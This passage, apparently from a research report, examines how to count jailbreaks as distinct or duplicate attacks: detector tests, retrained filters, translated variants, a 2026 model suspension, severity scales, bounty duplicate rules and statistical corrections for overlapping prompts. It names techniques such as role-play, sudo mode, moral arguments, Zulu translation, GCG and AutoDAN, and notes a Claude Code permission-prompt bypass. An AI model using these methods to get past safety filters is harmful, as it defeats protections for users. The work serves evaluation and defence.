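| Simulating a jailbreak | 4% |
| Moral argument for breaking the rules | 8% |

The superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreak belong to one family, so the training data still contained jailbreaks similar to each of them. It contained none similar to the moral argument. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more a jailbreak's strategy differs from the others, the less likely a detector is to catch it. That is plausible, but five types of jailbreak are weak evidence for it.

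The labels are another weakness. People labelled only some of the jailbreaks, including just ten moral arguments, and classifiers labelled the rest with somewhat above 80% accuracy. Some prompts of the type meant to be left out were probably mislabelled and stayed in the training data, which would make the detector look better at handling new types than it is.

For most of these techniques, training on the others was enough to stop at least 92% of attacks. Taken literally, the defender's rule would count those techniques as one attack, but it's more likely that handwritten jailbreaks share a vocabulary. Many mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or ethics, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that explicit talk about the model and its rules may itself be a sign of a jailbreak. The detector also learned from all the remaining types together, so it's unclear which of them provided the protection, and the defender's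 test needs a repair built from one version at a time.

### How quickly a fix ages

How often a trained filter misses later jailbreaks is a rough guide to how new those jailbreaks are. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks dated from February to December 2023, along with 19,650 harmless prompts. They separated each jailbreak into an "exploit", the text that carries the technique, and a "payload", the harmful request. When an exploit came without a request, they gave each copy a different request so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising common ones.

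The 3,900 jailbreaks contain far fewer distinct exploits. About 3,000 of them come from 76 exploits on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues sampled ten a day, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote counts. Most of the others came from a collection of forum posts, from which the researchers removed duplicates by source and time of posting. That method removes a second copy of the same post, but not a reworded version that somebody else posted a week later.

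A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers also retrained a detector every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the detector they never updated. Having people label every new prompt did not improve the results. But when the researchers started with only one week of labelled data, the detector trained on its own classifications did worse than the one trained on human labels, because its early mistakes became part of its later training data.

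Most of the later jailbreaks were therefore close enough to the early ones for an old fix to stop them. But an exploit from February could keep appearing in the sample for as long as it had votes, so the 5.5% miss rate covers both old and new exploits. The rate for new ones alone was presumably higher.

The retrained detector did much worse on kinds of attack that weren't in its training data. Piet and colleagues generated prompts with AutoDAN and with GCG, an automated method that adds a string of apparent nonsense to a request. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. The GuardrailAgent defence needed only a few AutoDAN examples to catch nearly all the other AutoDAN prompts. Under the defender's rule, then, AutoDAN's prompts are largely one attack, distinct from the handwritten jailbreaks, though many of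 those also use role-play.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests what a prompt can do, regardless of its wording. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, a language model removes the request and the monitor inserts ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds, the monitor reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG ones. The monitor is a good way to find reusable techniques that a filter has missed, but it can't show whether two techniques are the same.

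### Widening the fix on purpose

A developer can make a repair cover more than the reported jailbreak by having a language model write many variations on it and training a new filter on them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this approach, which it takes from *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues.

Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier filter, split by date into two halves. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%, a drop of about 95%. It also increased false alarms on some material, including a rise from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions.

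The later half may include the same people refining the same ideas, so the result is better evidence about variants than about unrelated techniques. The choice of variations matters too, because if the language model also translates the reported prompt into Zulu, the Zulu version becomes part of the fix and the developer can no longer use it as a test. Training on translations is good practice for protecting users, but a tester who wants to compare the two versions has to keep translations out of the training data.

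None of these experiments measures how well a repair built from English prompts stops their translations. Hawkins and colleagues studied only English, while Piet and colleagues and Anthropic don't separate their main results by language. Aziz and colleagues found that the harm signal usually survives in low-resource languages, though more weakly, which gives some reason to expect such a repair to work partially. A filter that detects this signal could miss many Zulu prompts if its cut-off was chosen for English, and a lower cut-off could catch more of them. A filter that relies on English phrases would find little to match in Zulu prompts.

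### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

What a fix covers became an urgent question in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

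Anthropic traces the order to the Amazon researchers' report. Their method got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still built the new filter, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, with public access returning the next day.

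Outside accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was and on which jailbreak caused the suspension. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes reports from Amazon and several other companies, and calls the severity contested. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post for 0DIN, instead blames a jailbreak that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post showed only a long-known way of coaxing a model to continue after it has refused, not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

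The defender's rule could help settle whether the Amazon and Pliny methods were related. Anthropic would build a filter from one method and test it on the other, then do the reverse. Anthropic's published figure of over 99% fills only the top left cell of the invented table.

Anthropic describes the new filter as blocking the *behaviour* in the report. A filter aimed at what the model does could stop a role-play and an encoded prompt equally well if both ask the model to find vulnerabilities. It would stop both because of what they request, even if their techniques had nothing in common. A tester can check for this by trying the same techniques with requests that the filter doesn't target.

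CNAS recommends that the US government set up a standing process for such incidents to reproduce each reported attack "and its variants" and test it on other companies' models. The results would fill in more of the table, though CNAS doesn't define "variant".

### What the severity scale measures

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

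- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak is level 0.

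Neither breadth nor discoverability measures novelty. Discoverability comes closest, but its scale is reversed, since public techniques score highest and one that took months of specialist work and stayed confidential scores 0. Breadth counts what a technique can be used for, so a Zulu version of an English jailbreak adds nothing if it unlocks the same tasks. A reviewer also has to decide which prompts use "the same" technique before scoring breadth.

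The draft's account of the axes has no rule for variants of a known technique, but it lets reviewers raise the level of a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix or that becomes worse when combined with other open findings. A Zulu version that still worked after the English one was fixed might qualify on either ground, though the reason for raising its level would be the danger it poses rather than its newness.

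### Paying for a variant

Anthropic already applies something like the defender's rule to ordinary security flaws. Under its May 2026 bounty terms, it pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause, and only for the first reproducible report of a flaw. Anthropic was then working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, and the terms warn that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. A report can therefore count as a duplicate before the fix is finished. The terms exclude jailbreaks, but the same principle would apply to them.

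The programmes that pay for jailbreaks are less specific. For flaws of medium severity or above, 0DIN splits the bounty among researchers who send duplicates within seven days of the first report, and pays extra for the better report if they differ in quality. In its *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide*, 0DIN asks researchers to identify both a strategy (the general approach) and a technique (the exact trick). Its examples of techniques include Base64, a fictional scenario and "multi-language context switching". A researcher who mixed Zulu into a known role-play could cite this list to argue that they had added a technique, but the guide doesn't make a new technique the test for originality.

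In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000, but the announcement has no rule on duplicates (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, though the company occasionally runs private campaigns for them.

A programme could apply the defender's rule while it reviews a submission. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could make a new filter from variations in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, although deploying it could take days. A reviewer with similar tools could build a filter from the earlier English submission and run the Zulu one through it the same afternoon. The fix may work in only one direction, so testing both ways would be fairer than basing payment on which submission arrived first.

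### The answer changes with the defence

Suppose a filter trained on the English role-play gives each prompt a risk score between 0 and 1, and blocks any prompt above a cut-off:

| Prompt | Risk score |
|---|---|
| English role-play | 0.95 |
| English paraphrase | 0.80 |
| Zulu translation | 0.60 |
| Harmless Zulu role-play | 0.50 |
| Unrelated encoded attack | 0.40 |

Whether the same prompts count as new attacks or duplicates depends on the cut-off. At 0.9, even the paraphrase counts as new. At 0.7, the paraphrase counts as a duplicate, and at 0.55 the Zulu translation does too. At 0.35, the encoded attack also counts as a duplicate, and the filter blocks harmless Zulu fiction.

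Real filters vary in the same way. A narrow filter makes paraphrases look like new attacks, as when synonym changes put 232 prompts below Chang and colleagues' similarity threshold. Different attacks look the same when a broad filter stops them all. For example, two jailbreaks that needed separate fixes on an older model might both fail against Fable 5, because Anthropic gave it a much larger safety margin than any earlier model.

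Hall reports how many jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on three successive Anthropic models: 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in such tests. But if the safeguards on Fable 5 counted as a single fix, the defender's rule could merge dozens of catalogued jailbreaks into one attack, even if they had little in common.

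This dependence is tolerable for a developer who wants to know whether the current model needs more work, but it is a serious drawback for a catalogue meant to last. A tester can reduce the problem by setting the false-alarm rate in advance, building the narrowest repair that reliably stops the original, and keeping a copy of it. The verdict should then name the repair, as in "the Zulu version is a duplicate for this filter at this false-alarm rate."

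## Counting attacks when versions overlap

A tester who has a rule for deciding which versions are the same attack still has to turn those decisions into a total. Multiplying requests by languages and kinds of rewrite easily produces a large one. Ifebi and colleagues used 385 requests in 18 languages, which makes 6,930 prompts, and their four kinds of rewrite bring the number to 27,720. Some of these prompts are hardly new text, since English is one of the 18 languages and none of the rewrites should change an English request much.

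### What 6,930 prompts are worth

Pollsters have a similar problem when they interview several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers. The usual correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish, converts n overlapping results into an equivalent number of independent ones:

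n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between requests. If ρ is 0, a request's result in one language doesn't help predict its result in another, and every prompt counts as an independent test. If ρ is 1, all 18 versions of a request succeed or fail together, and the 6,930 prompts count as only 385 independent tests.

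The denominator is called the design effect. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.5 = 9.5, so the 6,930 prompts carry about as much information as 730 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of about 3.1, the square root of the design effect. An overall success rate of 10% would have a margin of about 2.2 percentage points, instead of the 0.7 a tester would get by treating the prompts as independent.

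Adding more versions of each request soon makes little difference. As m grows, n_eff approaches the number of requests divided by ρ, so with 385 requests it cannot exceed 770 if ρ stays at 0.5. Using all 27,720 prompts would raise n_eff only from 730 to about 760. If the tester instead kept to 6,930 prompts but covered 770 requests in nine languages each, n_eff would be 1,386.

Measured values of ρ for translated jailbreaks are hard to find, but some exist for other tasks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for the overlap between translations made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages. That implies a ρ of about 0.28, which makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to about 700 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a ρ of 0.258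 among repeated answers to the same prompt, which made 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones.

At MGSM's value of ρ, the 6,930 prompts would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones. But a model's mathematical ability may carry over between languages better or worse than its refusals do, so testers should estimate ρ from their own results. Even a small ρ matters when there are many versions. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, a benchmark has an effective size of about 29% of its prompt count.

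A low ρ doesn't mean that every translation is a new attack. Suppose every request fails in English and succeeds in Zulu. The choice of request then makes no difference, so the formula doesn't reduce the count, even though the tester has found only one difference between the languages. The correction covers uncertainty from the choice of requests. For conclusions about untested languages, the sample size is 18 languages, however many prompts there are in each. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of correction. With 11 to 20 groups, according to the paper, tests designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

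Overlap can also make comparisons more precise. When a tester compares English with Zulu on the same requests, an unusually easy request raises both rates and largely cancels out of the difference. If results in the two languages have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have with separate sets of requests. *Who Gets Named* leaves the design effect out of its comparisons between models because every model received the same prompts.

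#### When every attack fails

If 6,930 independent prompts all failed, a tester could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 0.043%. If 385 independent prompts all failed, the limit would be 0.78%, 18 times higher. When a benchmark has no successes, the tester can't tell which limit is closer to the truth, because ρ can't be estimated when every result is the same.

The safe choice is to use the number of requests. The standard formula for an exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials, so Kaur advises against putting n_eff into it and recommends a statistical model that includes the overlap. That model still needs a value or an upper limit for ρ, and setting ρ to 1 gives 385 again.

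### Hundreds of jailbreaks from 67 components

FAR.AI had to deal with overlap between techniques in its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026. It built jailbreaks from 67 components, which it calls primitives, and most jailbreaks contain several. The components are 23 core strategies that carry the request, 21 additions such as personas and appeals to false authority, 17 ways of transforming text or turning it into another medium, and 6 follow-up messages. Each addition can be used or left out, so the additions alone allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. FAR.AI counted over 10⁸ possible jailbreaks, even after excluding invalid combinations.

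It tested 1,500 of them. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. Both sets were spread roughly evenly over the core strategies. The tests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive threats, and cyberattacks. A jailbreak had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI called it universal if it finally worked on at least 75% of the full set of 72. One that passed in several subjects counted once in the totals:

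| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

(The 385 for Grok is unrelated to the 385 requests above.) The counts are probably somewhat low, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified in a sample of 600 answers.

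FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports "hundreds of reliable jailbreaks" against the two weaker models. That is correct if each combination counts as a separate jailbreak. But a tester who counted by core strategy would report at most 23 for Grok, rather than 385. Claude and GPT would still differ from the weaker models, because their count is zero under either method.

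The report gives $58 as the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, but the announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every subject. None of the jailbreaks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. A count of attacks that work in at least one subject gives little information about how many work in all of them.

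### Discounting shared components

An appendix to the *AI Security Leaderboard* has a correction for redundancy. It lists the components of each jailbreak and removes any that appear in every jailbreak in the pool. For two jailbreaks u and v with remaining components P(u) and P(v), it then calculates the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either:

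R(u, v) = |P(u) ∩ P(v)| / |P(u) ∪ P(v)|

Each jailbreak also has a weight w, the estimated probability that it passes both a quick screen and a longer confirmation test. The effective number of attacks is

N_eff = (Σw)² / wᵀRw

wᵀRw is a sum over every ordered pair of jailbreaks, including each one paired with itself. Each pair adds the product of its two weights and its overlap. A jailbreak that never works has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum.

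The formula comes from the variance of an average. If several results each have variance σ² and their correlations are in the table R, their average with weights w has variance σ² × wᵀRw / (Σw)². An average of N independent results has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the formula. With m equal weights and the same correlation ρ between every pair, it reduces to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), the correction used for the 6,930 prompts. However, FAR.AI bases the correlations in R on shared components, so it assumes that jailbreaks with similar components are redundant without measuring whether they succeed on the same requests.

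#### Four translations and one other technique

Suppose a pool contains technique A in French, Zulu, Hindi and Korean, plus one version of technique B, which has nothing in common with A. All five have a weight of 1, so (Σw)² is 25. The five pairs of a jailbreak with itself contribute 5 to wᵀRw. The four translations form 12 ordered pairs with one another, and their contribution depends on what the tester treats as a component:

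| Treatment of translation | Overlap between two translations | wᵀRw | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component, whatever the language | 1 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 1.47 |
| A separate component for each language | 1/3 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2.78 |
| Nothing treated as shared | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two translations have an overlap of 1/3 because they share only A out of three components, which are A and the two languages.

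The same five prompts can therefore count as about one and a half attacks, nearly three, or five. FAR.AI treats data formats such as JSON and XML as settings within one component. Treating languages the same way gives a count of 1.47 attacks. That count would suit a tester who wants to know how many different ideas the pool contains, but not one who expects Zulu and French to need separate fixes.

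The formula gives 1.47 for these two techniques, rather than 2, because the versions are so unevenly divided between them. With one version of each technique, or four of each, the effective number would be exactly 2. It measures variety weighted by the number of versions, so it can't replace a plain count of techniques.

#### How removing an attack raises the count

The formula gives a misleading result for translations of a single technique. Without technique B, A is a component of every jailbreak left in the pool, so the formula drops A before measuring the overlap. If each language is its own component, the four translations then share nothing, and the effective number rises from 2.78 to 4 even though the pool has lost its only other technique.

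The five role-play versions from the start of the report have the same problem. If English, French, Zulu and Hindi in Latin letters are each a component, and the English paraphrase shares all its components with the original, the effective number with role-play included is 25/13, or 1.92. The published formula drops role-play because all five versions use it, and gives 25/7, or 3.57.

If "translation" is a single component, a pool of only translations of A has no distinguishing components left. The overlap is then zero divided by zero, so the tester has to set it to 1 by hand.

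Dropping common components is reasonable when they are packaging that every prompt shares. It doesn't distort FAR.AI's own results in this way, because no core strategy appears in every prompt in the pool. Someone who studies one technique in many languages should keep the technique in the calculation, or measure overlap against a fixed catalogue so that the result doesn't depend on what else is in the pool.

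Adding components that have no effect can also inflate the count. Two jailbreaks made of the same three components have an overlap of 1. If each gains a different persona, the overlap falls to 3/5, even if neither persona has any effect. This could easily happen when components are combined at random, because FAR.AI found that some components made little difference to success or reduced it. A tester could drop such components first, or measure overlap by whether two jailbreaks succeed on the same requests.

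#### What the correction does to cost

FAR.AI uses the correction to estimate what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the effective number without overlap to the effective number with overlap. In the example, a $100 estimate becomes $340 if translation counts as one component and $180 if each language counts separately. Counting translation as one component therefore makes a model look harder to break.

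FAR.AI reasons that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. That makes sense for a developer, who might stop all ten variations with one repair. It is less convincing for the attacker in the calculation, who tries the jailbreaks in random order and stops at the first that works. A working near-copy is as useful to this attacker as a working original, and the expected length of the search depends on how many jailbreaks work, however similar they are.

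### What merging hides

Counting too few attacks can be as misleading as counting too many. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 5% of the time in 17 languages and 90% of the time in the eighteenth. If all 18 versions count as one attack, its average success rate is 9.7%, which hides the fact that the safeguards have almost no effect in one language.

Grouping languages can hide such a result even when the groups seem sensible. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 11 open models that read both text and images. Attacks succeeded 39.34% of the time in high-resource languages and 39.96% in the others, but the rates for individual languages varied clearly. Ifebi and colleagues found that plain translation against Aya succeeded 95% of the time in Swahili but averaged only about 35% in the tier with the least training data, which doesn't include Swahili.

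*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reports results for each language. Translated attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 1.2% of the time in Dutch and 12.2% in Chinese. On the Apertus model of the same size, the rates were 7.9% in Arabic and 20.6% in Bulgarian. Each figure combines a main prompt template with its paraphrases, so success rates may differ between wordings in ways the figures don't show. The study reports the effect of paraphrasing separately.

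The effective number describes the precision of an average, so testers shouldn't use it to decide which languages a benchmark covers. If ρ is 0.5, cutting the 18 languages to 6 reduces the effective number only from about 730 to 660. The overall average would be nearly as precise with a third of the tests, but the tester would know nothing about the 12 missing languages.

An average over models can hide differences between languages too. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that use software tools, with an automated attacker that spread each harmful task over several messages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference between languages.

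Some attackers can switch languages until something works. For them, the relevant figure is the share of requests that succeed in at least one language, rather than the average success rate across languages or the rate in the worst single language.

Reporting the worst language can exaggerate the problem, because the worst of many noisy results is usually partly bad luck. Suppose the true success rate is 10% in all 18 languages and a tester tries 50 requests in each. If the results are independent, the highest measured rate will average about 18%. The tester should therefore repeat the test with new requests in the language that scored worst before reporting a special weakness there.

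### One set of results, several averages

Adding versions of a strong technique raises the overall success rate, as in the MLCommons example, and adding versions of a weak one lowers it. If technique A succeeds 60% of the time and technique B 10%, nine versions of A and one of B average 55%, while one of A and nine of B average 15%. A developer could make a model look safer by adding paraphrases of attacks it already resists.

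Weighting can remove this effect, but the tester has to choose what to weight. In this invented example, ten versions are tried on the same requests:

| Technique | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 40% (6 versions) | 80% (1 version) |
| Encoding | 10% (2 versions) | 20% (1 version) |

These results have at least four defensible averages:

| What counts equally | Calculation | Overall rate |
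|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | (6 × 40 + 80 + 2 × 10 + 20) / 10 | 36.0% |
| Each technique | (45.7 + 13.3) / 2 | 29.5% |
| Each language | (32.5 + 50) / 2 | 41.3% |
| Each combination of technique and language | (40 + 80 + 10 + 20) / 4 | 37.5% |

Weighting by prompt is the usual choice and the hardest to justify, since the number of versions mostly reflects how easily the tester could produce them. It would make sense if the mix of prompts matched what people send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks than to these queries, but we can't assume that they contain each kind of attack in realistic proportions.

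Giving each technique equal weight suits a benchmark meant to cover many kinds of attack, but the result then depends on how techniques are classified, because splitting role-play into two techniques would double its influence. English can also still dominate if most versions of each technique are in English. Giving each language equal weight solves that problem but leaves the mix of techniques uneven within each language. Giving each combination of technique and language equal weight solves both problems, but a combination with one version then counts as much as one with six, and the result is less precise.

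A developer might prefer to weight languages by how much people use them. If 95% of conversations were in English and 5% in Zulu, and the two techniques counted equally, the overall rate would be 26.3%. That rate describes the average conversation, but it mostly hides the 50% rate in Zulu. A tester can avoid some of these choices by balancing the versions in advance, as FAR.AI did when it gave each core strategy a roughly even share of the pool.

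Benchmarks also differ in how they combine several versions of one request. Some average the results, while others count the request as broken if any version works. The "any version" rule fairly describes a persistent attacker, but it favours whichever attack gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another, GCG, had 31%. The first attack could choose the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while GCG had only one answer.

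### What a benchmark should report

A single total can't serve readers who count in different ways, so a benchmark should give the numbers behind it. The entries for an invented benchmark might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requests | 200, or 180 groups after merging near-copies |
| Techniques | 6 |
| Languages | 10, with any change of script listed separately |
| Versions | 3 wordings for each technique and language, making 36,000 prompts |
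| Rule for duplicates | Same technique and language, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 |
| Weighting | Every combination of technique and language counts equally |
| Results | Successes and scored answers for each technique in each language |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals from resampling the 180 groups |

A statement of the rule needs to include its threshold and any model used to apply it, such as the encoder in this example. Under the defender's rule, the entry would include the repair and its false-alarm rate.

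The number of scored answers matters because it can differ between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Apertus got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. Its 9.0% success rate in Amharic therefore comes from the minority of prompts it could handle, which may not be typical of the rest.

A rate's numerator and denominator should count the same unit. Kaur gives the example of the documentation for Anthropic's old Claude 2 model, which describes five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 answers, and reports that four prompts produced a harmful answer. It doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would get a harmful answer. Kaur also reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the documents described the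 overlap between results.

Attacks that adapt to the model's replies need a different unit of counting. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, changing each one in response to the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. Repeating the trial means starting again with no information from the earlier attempt.

#### Resampling whole requests

To calculate the intervals, the tester draws 180 groups at random from the 180 in the benchmark, allowing repeats. Each drawn group includes all its results, in every language, technique and wording. The tester recalculates the success rates from this new sample, then repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times. The interval for each success rate is the middle 95% of its recalculated values. Keeping each group whole preserves the overlap, so the tester doesn't need to estimate ρ. The method also works for weighted averages and for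 differences between languages.

For a plain average, Miller provides a formula that serves the same purpose without resampling, and recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. Merging near-copies beforehand is important for collections such as AdvBench, where many requests repeat one another.

Resampling individual prompts makes the intervals too narrow when some are versions of the same task. Talokar and colleagues report a success rate of 49.8% for GPT-5.1 on prompts that don't name the tools to use, with a margin of 10.2 points. There are 88 of these prompts, two wordings for each of 44 tasks. Eighty-eight independent prompts would give a margin of about 10.4 points, so the researchers appear to have resampled prompts instead of tasks. If ρ between the two wordings were 0.5, the margin would be about 12.8 points. Resampling prompts would understate the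 margin much more in a benchmark with 18 languages.

Even correct resampling can't show how the results would change with other techniques or languages, and it becomes unreliable with few requests. The MLCommons benchmark has only 24 requests for each kind of harm, below the minimum of about 50 groups that *GYROval* cites.

Besides its averages, a benchmark can most usefully publish a table with one row per answer, listing the request, technique, language, version, model and result. Anyone who disagrees with the benchmark's rule for counting versions can merge or split them and recalculate the results. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison afterwards because the original study didn't keep records this detailed. The table can identify prompts and techniques by code number, so it needn't give attackers anything to copy.
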